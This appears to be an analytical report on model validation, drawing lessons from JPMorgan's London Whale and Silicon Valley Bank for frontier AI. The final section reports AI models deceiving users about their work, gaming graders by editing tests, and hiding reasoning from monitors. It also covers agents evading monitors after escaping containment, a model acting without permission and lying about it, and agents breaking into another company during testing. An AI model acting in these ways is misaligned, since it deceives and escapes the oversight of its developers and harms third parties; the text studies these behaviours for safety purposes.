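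A back-test of 40 trading days might have been long enough to catch an error of this size. JPMorgan's reported VaR was the loss it expected to exceed on 5% of days, so a correct model should average two exceedances in 40 days. If the true risk is twice the model's figure and returns are normal, losses exceed the figure on about 20% of days, or eight in 40. A reviewer who rejected any model with five or more exceedances would catch this one about 93% of the time and wrongly reject 5% of correct models. But the test would have worked only if the reviewers had used all 40 days and the same spreadsheets the office later used.

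The bank dropped the new model in May and went back to the old one. It then restated the office's VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. It found the formula error only after that. IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* quotes Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blaming "sloppy implementation".

### The loss and the warnings from other measures

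The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012, by the Senate subcommittee's measure, which offsets opposing positions. On April 13, Dimon dismissed press reports about it as a "tempest in a teapot," although the portfolio had by then lost more than $1 billion. The bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion on May 10. Losses reached at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

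Correct VaR figures alone would not have shown how much the bank could lose. If daily results are independent, risk grows with the square root of time, so a daily VaR of $132 million corresponds to about $1 billion over 60 trading days. The actual loss was six times that, partly because the positions were too large to sell without moving the price. A good validator would have described this limit of VaR near the top of her report.

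Some of the bank's other risk measures worked. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. One measure, which estimated the portfolio's losses over a year under extreme conditions, reached $6.3 billion around the end of February. A senior risk manager in the office thought the result looked like "garbage." The estimate was very close to the eventual loss, though partly by luck, because the traders kept changing the portfolio.

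The task force also found, according to *CFO* magazine, that some of the office's risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the traders, and that their chief had only just taken the job. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) had already called the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems poor.

The bank's internal check on the traders' prices also failed. A valuation control group was responsible for comparing those prices with independent ones. The SEC, the US securities regulator, concluded in 2013 that the group was understaffed and poorly supervised. On the day the bank disclosed the $2 billion loss, it also told investors that its disclosure controls were effective. It later had to restate its first-quarter results because traders had overvalued their positions.

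In January 2013 the bank agreed to consent orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC that required it to fix its controls. It agreed to pay about $920 million to US and UK regulators in September and another $100 million to the US derivatives regulator in October. Together, the penalties were about a sixth of the loss.

Influence was the most clearly missing of the three conditions for effective challenge. The Model Review Group was separate from the investment office and had found that the spreadsheets were unreliable, but it didn't withhold approval or make the office keep its promise. Competence was weak too, because the reviewers accepted a poor test and missed the formula error. On incentives, the task force found some evidence that pressure from the office sped up the review and may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook problems, but it's hard to tell how much this mattered.

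### Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate models

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their deposits. As venture capital funding surged, the bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money if they doubted the bank. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve, 2023) describes in detail what followed.

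Banks usually measure interest-rate risk in two ways. They forecast net interest income, which is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, over the next year or two. They also estimate how a rise in rates would change the economic value of equity, which is the present value of the bank's assets minus that of its liabilities. The second measure captures losses on long-term bonds that may not affect income for years.

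It also depends heavily on how long the bank expects to keep its deposits. Customers can withdraw most deposits at any time, but many leave them for years, so the bank has to estimate their duration. Duration is roughly the percentage by which something's value falls when rates rise by one percentage point. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of equity. If its assets have a duration of four years, they lose $8 billion when rates rise by two percentage points.

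**How an assumption about deposits changes the measured risk (invented numbers)**

| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits | Loss of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | $8.0 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.2 billion (66%) |
| 3 years | $8.0 billion | $5.5 billion | $2.5 billion (31%) |

The bank halves its measured risk by doubling the assumed duration, without selling any bonds. If its limit is a 40% loss of equity, the change also brings the bank back within that limit.

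Silicon Valley Bank did something similar. It had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, shortly after the Federal Reserve began raising rates, the bank increased the assumed duration of its deposits, relying on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's reviewers judged the change poorly supported. Much of the deposit base was new, so the bank had little history to estimate from. Rising rates also tend to make customers withdraw money sooner, so the bank changed the assumption in the wrong direction.

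Its managers paid more attention to net interest income, which its model predicted would rise with interest rates. During 2022, they removed hedges against higher rates to protect income if rates fell. By the end of the year, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, a gap nearly as large as all its equity.

The bank also failed its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. Its managers responded partly by adopting less conservative assumptions. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific's summary of the Federal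 Reserve Inspector General's review.

### What risk staff, auditors and examiners did

The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. Examiners criticized the board, the risk department and internal audit in the same month, so the bank couldn't count on internal audit, its third line of defense, to make up for weaknesses in the risk department, its second.

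**What examiners did at Silicon Valley Bank**

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, including stress tests and plans for raising cash in an emergency |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings, on board oversight, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | Lowered the bank's rating for management and began work on an informal enforcement action |
| October 2022 | Told senior managers they were concerned about interest-rate risk |
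| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Were still preparing the enforcement action when the bank failed |

In 2020 and 2021, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. By then, the bonds had already lost most of the value they would lose before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that its supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and did too little about the ones they found.

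Influence was again the clearest missing condition. Managers had a warning from the interest-rate measure, but nobody made them reduce the risk or properly justify the new assumption. Their incentives were also bad. There is much less published evidence about the bank's model validators than about JPMorgan's, so it's difficult to judge whether they lacked the skill to challenge the deposit study or challenged it without success. The OCC had warned in 2000 about changed assumptions, so a competent validator should at least have known to ask why the duration had changed.

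### Three explanations for the failures

A lack of independence could explain why the risk managers inside JPMorgan's investment office failed, and they said themselves that they weren't independent enough. It explains the Model Review Group's failure less well, because that group was already outside the office. Moving it further away wouldn't have given it a better back-test, and might have made it even less likely to find out whether the office had automated its spreadsheets.

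Another explanation is that the checkers lacked skill or resources. There is good evidence for this at JPMorgan, where an inexperienced developer worked without enough help. A reviewer who rebuilt the calculation from scratch would probably have found the wrong divisor. Better reviewers could plausibly have stopped the model in January, when the portfolio's losses for the year were only around $100 million. At Silicon Valley Bank, more skill would have helped less. The bank had been breaching its interest-rate limits for years, so a validator who blocked the new assumption would only have restored a warning that managers were used to ignoring.

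Refusing to approve the model might have mattered at JPMorgan, although the most pessimistic explanation of both failures is that managers would have overridden any validator. JPMorgan's managers raised a limit when the office broke it and tolerated breaches of many others, and Silicon Valley Bank's managers twice changed a measure that gave bad results. But JPMorgan's temporary VaR limit was due to expire at the end of January, so if the reviewers had refused, the office would have had to cut its positions or ask Dimon for another increase, this time without being able to promise a lower figure. He might have agreed again, but he would have had more reason to ask what the traders were doing.

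Overriding is the better explanation for Silicon Valley Bank, although the evidence isn't conclusive. Examiners have far more power than a validator, and even they couldn't get the bank to fix its problems in time. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. But the examiners were slow to use their power, so the managers might have obeyed a clear order in 2021.

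The disagreement mainly affects which remedy to choose. A validator whom managers overrule lacks influence by definition, so this explanation fits the theory of effective challenge. But it means the bank needs a board that will enforce limits against the bank's own executives, or a supervisor that will do so when the board won't. Hiring better validators or moving them to another department wouldn't solve the problem.

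JPMorgan and the Senate subcommittee, which produced the main reports, also had a stake in which explanation readers accepted. *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) called the bank's report an "inside job" and pointed out that the task force's view of Dimon was consistent with his view of himself. A bank's managers would generally rather hear that a spreadsheet was wrong than that they ignored hundreds of breached limits. The subcommittee did not share that interest and put much more weight on the breaches, although politicians benefit from finding people to blame.

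The Federal Reserve was also investigating itself. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* reported that Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, called the result an "unflinching" self-assessment. He also partly blamed a shift towards less assertive supervision, most of which happened before he took office in July 2022. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called his account of that shift the most interesting part of the review but also the vaguest. The dates of the examiners' findings are more reliable, since the Federal Reserve had little reason to publish a timeline that made its own staff look slow unless it was accurate.

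### Failures become public and prevented losses do not

These two cases are a biased sample because a validator who stops a bad model produces no headlines, hearings or published emails. Suppose 200 banks have validators, and 20 of those banks would otherwise suffer a disastrous model failure. If the validators prevent 16 of the failures, the public sees four disasters, all at banks with validators. It would see the same thing if only four banks had ever been at risk and the validators had prevented nothing. Investigating the four disasters therefore could not show whether the validators were extremely valuable or useless.

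The same bias makes it hard to identify causes. An investigator who searches a failed bank for weak controls will nearly always find some. If 60% of all banks have an understaffed validation unit, two banks picked at random have a 36% chance of both having one, even if understaffing has nothing to do with failure. To learn whether a weakness matters, the investigator has to know how common it is at banks that survived. This is why the comparison of Silicon Valley Bank's open findings with those of its peers is valuable, but nobody has a similar figure for how often other banks approved models with unreliable spreadsheets.

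Bank supervision is confidential, which makes this harder still. The Federal Reserve released many of its documents on Silicon Valley Bank only because the bank had failed. A bank that withdrew a bad deposit assumption after an examiner's complaint in 2022 would have no reason to announce the change.

The cases are still good evidence that particular safeguards can fail. One approval at JPMorgan shows that a separate validation unit can pass a seriously flawed model, but not how often this happens. JPMorgan probably learned more about the frequency after the losses, when, according to IBTimes UK, it reviewed all its VaR models for market risk. The number of serious errors in models that the Model Review Group had already approved would measure the group's work much better than its most famous mistake does.

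## What studies across banks show

Studies of many banks by researchers and supervisors provide decent evidence that validation finds errors, weaker evidence that it reduces losses, and very little evidence that it works because validators are independent. Each claim can be true without the others. A validator might find dozens of errors that would never have cost the bank much, and a skilled validator with plenty of time might prevent a disaster even though she reports to the head of trading.

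### What European supervisors found in approved models

Many large euro area banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which supervisors must approve and the banks must validate. In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB) began to recheck these models, partly because of concerns that their results varied between banks for reasons unrelated to risk. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Inspectors reported more than 5,800 deficiencies, or about 29 per investigation, and graded about 30% of them as severe.

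**How often the ECB's investigations produced at least one severe finding**

| Type of model | Subject of the finding | Share of investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and small businesses | Probability of default | 67% |
| Loans to households and small businesses | Share of a loan lost after a default | 95% |
| Loans to larger companies and banks | Either of these | 96% |
| Trading risk | VaR methods | About 60% |
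| Risk that a trading partner defaults | Validation and governance | 60% |

These rates are high for models that supervisors had already approved. They would probably be lower for a typical model, because the ECB picked the most important credit models and focused on the topics it thought contributed most to the unexplained variation. The ECB also acknowledged that some banks had followed an older national reading of the rules, or rules that were unclear at the time, and a validator could hardly have caught deficiencies of that kind. The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using their models, though often with restrictions.

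The restrictions are a better guide to how serious the problems were. The review led to 253 decisions addressed to banks, and 74% of those decisions restricted or modified the use of a model. Together with model changes the ECB approved during the review, these restrictions raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount the investigated models covered. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets weighted by riskiness, and the bank has to hold capital equal to a percentage of them. If a bank has €15 of equity for every €100 of risk-weighted assets, a 5% rise in those assets lowers its capital ratio from 15% to 14.3%. The review lowered banks' capital ratios by about that much on average, 0.71 percentage points.

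The 12% measures how much more cautious the ECB wanted the banks to be, not losses they had failed to predict. The ECB restricted some models because banks lacked representative data on losses, and some of those models might have turned out to be right. The ECB (2021) therefore overstated the result a little when it told the press that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated."

In a separate review of how 55 banks governed their credit models, the ECB made 45 formal findings. Internal validation accounted for 14 of them, more than any other subject. Banks often lacked appropriate tests, such as back-tests, or adequate thresholds for judging the results. Some hadn't organized validation to be independent, and some internal audit departments lacked staff or skill.

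The ECB's review is good evidence that another careful check of a model finds faults. It is weaker evidence of how well the banks' own validators had done, because the ECB could count only the faults that remained. If ten faults remained, the validators could have removed 90 of 100 or only ten of 20.

### Errors in the bank's favor

If banks made only honest mistakes, their models should overstate risk about as often as they understate it. Three groups of researchers looked for a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce.

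Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual loans in Germany, where banks could use their own credit models to set capital requirements from 2007. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. At a bank that expected 2% of its borrowers to default, 2.5% to 3% would default, which is 25% to 50% more than expected.

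The financial crisis began in the same year, and an unexpected recession can make any forecast of defaults look too low. According to *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), the German study by Behn and colleagues dealt with this by looking at companies with at least two loans from the same bank, where the bank's model set the capital requirement for one loan and a standard formula set it for the other. Banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans under the model, yet those loans were more likely to default. A recession would have affected both kinds of loan, so it can't easily explain the difference. The underreporting was also greater at banks that gained more from it.

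Plosser and Santos studied US syndicated loans, which several banks share. Their data covered 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans from the second quarter of 2010 to the third quarter of 2013. Each bank reported its own estimate of the same borrower's chance of default, so the researchers could compare estimates of the same risk. Banks with less capital reported lower estimates. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with a lot was as large as one percentage point, while the median estimate was 0.7%. For a typical loan, a gap that large could change risk-weighted assets by a third.

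A bold bank might hold little capital and also sincerely believe its borrowers are safe. To allow for this, Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time, and they still found that lower capital went with lower risk estimates. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, which suggests that those banks relied on other information when their own money was at stake. Both results also appear in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018).

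Plosser and Santos used a weaker benchmark than the German study because they compared banks' estimates with each other instead of with actual defaults. On average, only 2.4 banks reported estimates for each loan, so the median was often the midpoint between two estimates. The banks disagreed in a self-serving pattern, but the comparison doesn't show whether the low estimates were too low or the high ones too high.

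Some differences between banks' estimates also have innocent causes. A 2013 Federal Reserve working paper found that nine banks' default estimates for shared loans differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links such disagreement to differences between banks' credit models, as well as to their incentives and private information.

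Trading risk is easier to study because a bank's losses show within days whether its VaR was plausible. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from large US, European and Canadian banks for 2002–2013. A correct 99% model should produce 0.63 exceedances in a quarter of 63 trading days. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 before the crisis, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards. In calm years, then, the banks overstated their risk.

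The study found that when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceedances in the next quarter. A bank that started with a correct model would then have 1.8 exceedances in 63 days. Its "99%" VaR would cover only about 97% of days, like the inaccurate model in the back-testing example.

Banks short of capital may have had worse models, especially in the crisis. Begley and colleagues tested this by comparing banks on either side of the boundary between the Basel Committee's green and yellow zones, which falls between four and five exceedances in the past year. A bank with four has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring extra scrutiny and a higher capital multiplier, while a bank with five has less to lose from one more. Banks just over the boundary had almost five times as many exceedances in the next quarter as banks just under it. Their models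 may have been somewhat worse, but one extra exceedance in a year is unlikely to reflect a difference in model quality large enough to explain that gap.

None of these researchers observed the validators, who may have prevented much larger errors. But the pattern points to a weakness in how US supervisors defined independence, which was as separation from a model's developers and users. That separation helps when a trading desk wants a lower risk estimate than the rest of the bank does. It does little when capital is short, because then the whole bank, including the executives the head of validation reports to, gains from a lower estimate.

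### The Federal Reserve's reviewers

The Federal Reserve had no capital requirement of its own to reduce when it built models for its annual stress tests, and it expected its staff to follow the 2011 guidance. *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (OIG), describes how well they did so, based on a sample of about 16% of the main models from the 2013–2014 tests and interviews with ten reviewers.

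For the following year's tests, the Federal Reserve recruited about 85 reviewers from across its organization to validate models alongside their normal jobs. They had two months for the initial review and another three weeks to check developers' responses to critical findings. Large banks generally had full-time validators who worked all year, and the Federal Reserve's own validation unit called this the biggest gap between its practice and the industry's.

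Because the review period was short, developers sometimes changed a model after the reviewers had gone back to their other work. Several reviewers told the OIG that they couldn't check such changes before the Federal Reserve used the model, and some didn't know about the changes at all. The validation unit had found a significantly higher risk of error in models that developers changed substantially at this stage. Some of these changes were responses to the reviewers' findings, so a bank or agency that counts changed models as successes may be including models with new errors.

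The reviewers' reports also made the checks look more complete than they were. Nine of the ten reviewers told the OIG that something had limited their work, such as too little time or poor documentation, but only three had mentioned any limitation in their reports. One team skipped checking a vendor's model because it was widely used and therefore trusted, and didn't record that decision. Ten interviews are too few for a precise rate, and the OIG deliberately favored higher-risk models. Still, a manager who read only the reports would have had too much confidence in several of these models.

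The validation unit had found many of the problems before the OIG did. Its 2014 review identified "fundamental weaknesses" in how the Federal Reserve governed these models, and noted that examiners who found similar problems at a bank would typically have formally demanded corrections. The Federal Reserve decided to move to full-time validators, based mainly at its Minneapolis bank, by the end of 2016. Full-time validators have more time for reviews, but fewer people look at each model over the years. Six of the ten interviewees stressed that models need fresh scrutiny, and the OIG recommended a plan to provide it.

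GAO published a second review, *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals*, a year later, in 2016. According to Mondaq's *US Government Accountability Office Reports on Limitations in Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, model risk management was one of three areas that GAO thought could make the tests less effective. GAO made 15 recommendations, and the Federal Reserve generally agreed with them. American Banker's *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes* quotes a PwC consultant who called the recommendations "really tweaks."

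These reviews suggest that removing the profit motive isn't enough. The Federal Reserve's reviewers didn't build the models and had no bonus that depended on them, though they and the developers ultimately answered to the same director. Their main problem was too little time. A bank could check whether its validators have enough time by comparing the hours each review needs with the hours available, and by tracking how many models are waiting for review and how many changes go live unchecked.

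### Strong risk departments and smaller losses

Finding errors is useful only if it leads to better decisions. The best-known attempt to link strong risk controls with smaller losses is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012). Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of risk management at 72 listed US bank holding companies for 1994–2009. These companies held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

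The index has six components. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether he is an executive officer, whether he is among the five best-paid executives, and how his pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors has financial experience, and whether it meets more often than average. A statistical procedure combines the six into one number.

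Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by how far its shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks whose risk management index was one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.64% lower risk on this measure in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, when a bank raised its index by one standard deviation, its risk fell by about 13% the next year. That would reduce the average fall on the worst days over this period from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

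Cautious banks may be more likely to choose strong controls, which could produce the same result even if the controls did nothing. Suppose there are 100 cautious banks, which lose 2% in a crisis, and 100 bold ones, which lose 6%. If 80 of the cautious banks and 20 of the bold ones have a powerful chief risk officer, the banks with such an officer lose 2.8% on average and the others lose 5.2%, even though the officers have no effect on losses.

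Selection can also hide the benefit of controls. If banks hire strong risk managers because they plan to take large risks, the managers may look useless even when they prevent large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both patterns. Banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger controls. But the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker controls in later years and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that banks have lasting differences in their attitudes to risk that matter, and these would exaggerate the benefit of controls.

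Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which ruled out differences in attitude that never change. Changes in attitude were harder to rule out. A new chief executive who dislikes risk, for example, might sell the most dangerous assets and promote the chief risk officer in the same month. The researchers used further statistical tests to separate the effect of stronger controls from that of changing attitudes. They concluded that changing attitudes probably don't explain the whole result, but admitted that the two effects are very hard to tell apart. Banks with stronger controls also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for a more complicated relationship between a bank's size and its holdings.

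The study supports the idea that high-ranking risk managers reduce losses, and high rank is close to what the agencies meant by influence. It supports validation only indirectly, because none of the six ingredients concerns models. A well-paid chief risk officer could make validators more powerful by backing them in disputes with traders, but he could also reduce losses without their help by refusing to let the bank buy certain assets.

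### Separating independence from everything else

None of these studies compares similar banks with and without independent validation. Much of the data also predates the 2011 guidance, and the German study and the ECB's review cover banks to which the guidance didn't apply. The strongest evidence that validators' independence matters is therefore that models' errors tend to favor the banks, but this mainly shows that incentives distort models. It doesn't show that validators reduced the distortion at the banks that already had them.

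The ECB could probably learn more from its own records of which banks failed to make validation independent and how many severe faults inspectors found in each bank's models. If banks with less independent validators had more faults than other banks of similar size and business, that would be useful evidence, although badly run banks may have both problems for other reasons. The ECB thought governance, including validation, contributed less than banks' modeling choices to the unexplained differences in their results, but it said it couldn't demonstrate this.

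An experiment could in principle settle whether independent validation reduces losses, but it would take too long to be practical. Suppose independent validators halve a bank's chance of a disastrous model failure from 2% to 1% a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 bank-years of data from banks with independent validators and as many from banks without them. With 40 large banks split randomly into two equal groups, collecting this data would take more than a century.

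The withdrawal of the 2011 guidance in April 2026 may create a natural experiment, since some US banks will probably loosen their validation and others won't. However, each bank will choose for itself, and the cautious banks may keep the strongest validators, as in the invented example above. A sharp legal threshold would help because researchers could compare banks just above and just below it. The new guidance's $30 billion threshold is neither sharp nor binding, so banks on either side may behave much the same.

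Testing whether independence helps validators find and report errors would be much easier. A bank could plant known errors in copies of its models and give the copies to two groups of validators with the same skills, time and access to the code. One group would report to the trading desk and the other to the risk department. If the independent group reported 60% of the errors and the other group 45%, the bank would need about 170 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The bank would have to keep the experiment secret from both groups, because validators who know they are being tested will try harder than usual.

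## Which validation methods carry over to frontier AI models

Even a fully independent validator needs methods that work on the model she is checking. The Federal Reserve and OCC's three core elements of validation were outcomes analysis, evaluation of conceptual soundness, and ongoing monitoring. The agencies designed them for models that have a stated purpose and produce numbers. A frontier AI model writes text and code, and as an agent it can also run programs and use websites for hours.

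### Harms that developers can count, and harms they can't

Some harms from AI models are common enough to count. For example, a chatbot may claim to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a new training method cut the rate of such deception from 31.4% to 14.2% in conversations that resembled real use. If the developer tests 1,000 conversations, the margin of error on the lower figure is about two percentage points. The developer can later compare the rate in tests with the rate after release, much as a bank compares predicted defaults with actual ones.

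There is no such record for catastrophic harms, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. A developer can run tests instead, but even if the model passes all of them, the results only put an upper limit on its failure rate. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

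**What a clean test record can rule out**

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow at one million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

A developer who wants to show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses therefore needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If the model fails once, she needs about 474,000 tests in total. Even a model with a true failure rate of one in a million has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 tests.

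AI developers can test many copies of a model at the same time. If each test takes an hour, 1,000 copies can complete 300,000 tests in less than two weeks. Banks lack this advantage because they can't rerun a recession to test a model again.

It is harder to make the tests independent and similar to real use. Suppose a developer writes 300 scenarios and runs each one 1,000 times with slightly different wording. If the model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, she learns about as much from the 300,000 runs as she would from 300 tests, and nothing about situations she didn't think of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment and describes how well results generalize to unfamiliar situations as a central research question.

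Malicious users also make the average failure rate less informative. Ordinary users rarely encounter a weakness that affects one request in 100,000, but an attacker can search for it and exploit it every time.

### Reviewing a model that has no theory

The validator of a VaR model can ask why its developers chose a normal distribution. Nobody can explain a large neural network in the same way, because a training procedure adjusted its billions of parameters until the outputs scored well.

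A reviewer can still examine the choices people made about training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If a coding task lets the model edit the tests that decide its score, training may reward cheating, and a reviewer can notice this without understanding the network. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's training guidelines call for automated and human reviews of training data and for AI agents that find and repair faulty tasks. Reviewing training data and tasks is the closest equivalent to checking a bank model's data and assumptions, but it is weaker because a model can learn something its developers didn't intend even from tasks that look fine.

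Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. If researchers find a pattern of activity that reliably accompanies deception, they may be able to catch lies that can't be detected from the model's text. Failing to find the pattern is weaker evidence of honesty, since the network may produce deception in a way they haven't identified. A validator can therefore get useful warnings from interpretability, but not yet the full account of a model that she would expect from a bank's documentation.

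A validator can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, known as the chain of thought. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects what determines the answer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends never showing the chain of thought to automated graders, because a model that loses points for its stated reasoning could learn to hide that reasoning.

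### Safety cases

A reviewer who can't inspect a theory of the model can still inspect the developer's argument that the model is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. They thought safety cases could also be useful for frontier AI, but that these would need more work before they could substantially inform decisions.

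OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The documentation should reportedly cover alignment training (which aims to make the model behave as intended), containment and live monitoring. Another member of the team then writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.

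Safety cases are attractive mainly because they can break a rare event into more common ones. Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent in training won't attack another company. She argues that the agent attempts an attack in at most 1% of tasks, that at most 2% of attempts get past containment, and that the monitors miss at most 10% of the attempts that do. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 50,000 per task. Showing this directly would take about 150,000 tests without a failure, by the rule of three. Testing the three claims separately would take about 300, 150 and 30 tests, or 480 in total.

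Nearly all of this reduction in risk comes from assuming that the 10% evasion rate still applies to agents that have escaped. If an agent skilled enough to get past containment can evade the monitors 80% of the time, the risk is eight times higher, or one in 6,250. Bank validators have the same problem with models of extreme loan losses, whose results depend heavily on a correlation they can't check well. A validator should therefore concentrate on how the claims depend on each other, and test the monitors on agents that have escaped in a simulation.

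An argument can also overlook a way for things to go wrong. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi worries about relying on lists of known risks. He thinks fully implementing OpenAI's guidelines would be a huge improvement on current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. This seems right, and it is a reason to treat the safety case as a set of claims for a validator to try to disprove. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, plans to assess four such claims for OpenAI, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that models haven't attempted this during internal use.

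### Open-ended uses and fast changes

A bank's validator could compare a model's stated purpose with how the bank used it. A general-purpose AI model has no such purpose, since one customer may use it to repair software and another to draft a will. An inventory entry listing its intended uses would be either very vague or very long.

A developer can still specify what an agent may do without asking. OpenAI tests this as "scope authorization," and it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of the results. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, the model carried out tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. Tests before release can therefore uncover common failures and lead a developer to cancel a release, but they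 can't rule out rare catastrophes.

OpenAI cancelled this release less than a month after launching its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a yearly review like a bank's would skip several versions. Validators of AI models need tests they can repeat on each version within days, and some way to find out what the tests missed.

Monitoring real use can do the latter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that OpenAI first gave to a limited internal group. The model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. Bank supervisors similarly recommended studying users' overrides because people who use a model notice things its validators didn't look for.

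### Why a check before release comes too late

A VaR model can't lose money during testing because nobody trades on its results yet, but an AI agent can do damage during training or testing if it can reach other computers. During a test in July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

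OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. In May, its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied risk assessment to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described separate stages for research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. The September guidelines add checks within the first stage, but The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

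A model can also become more dangerous partway through a stage. The September guidelines partly address this by requiring a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to 卜. Another approach is to time reviews by what a model can do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability threshold.

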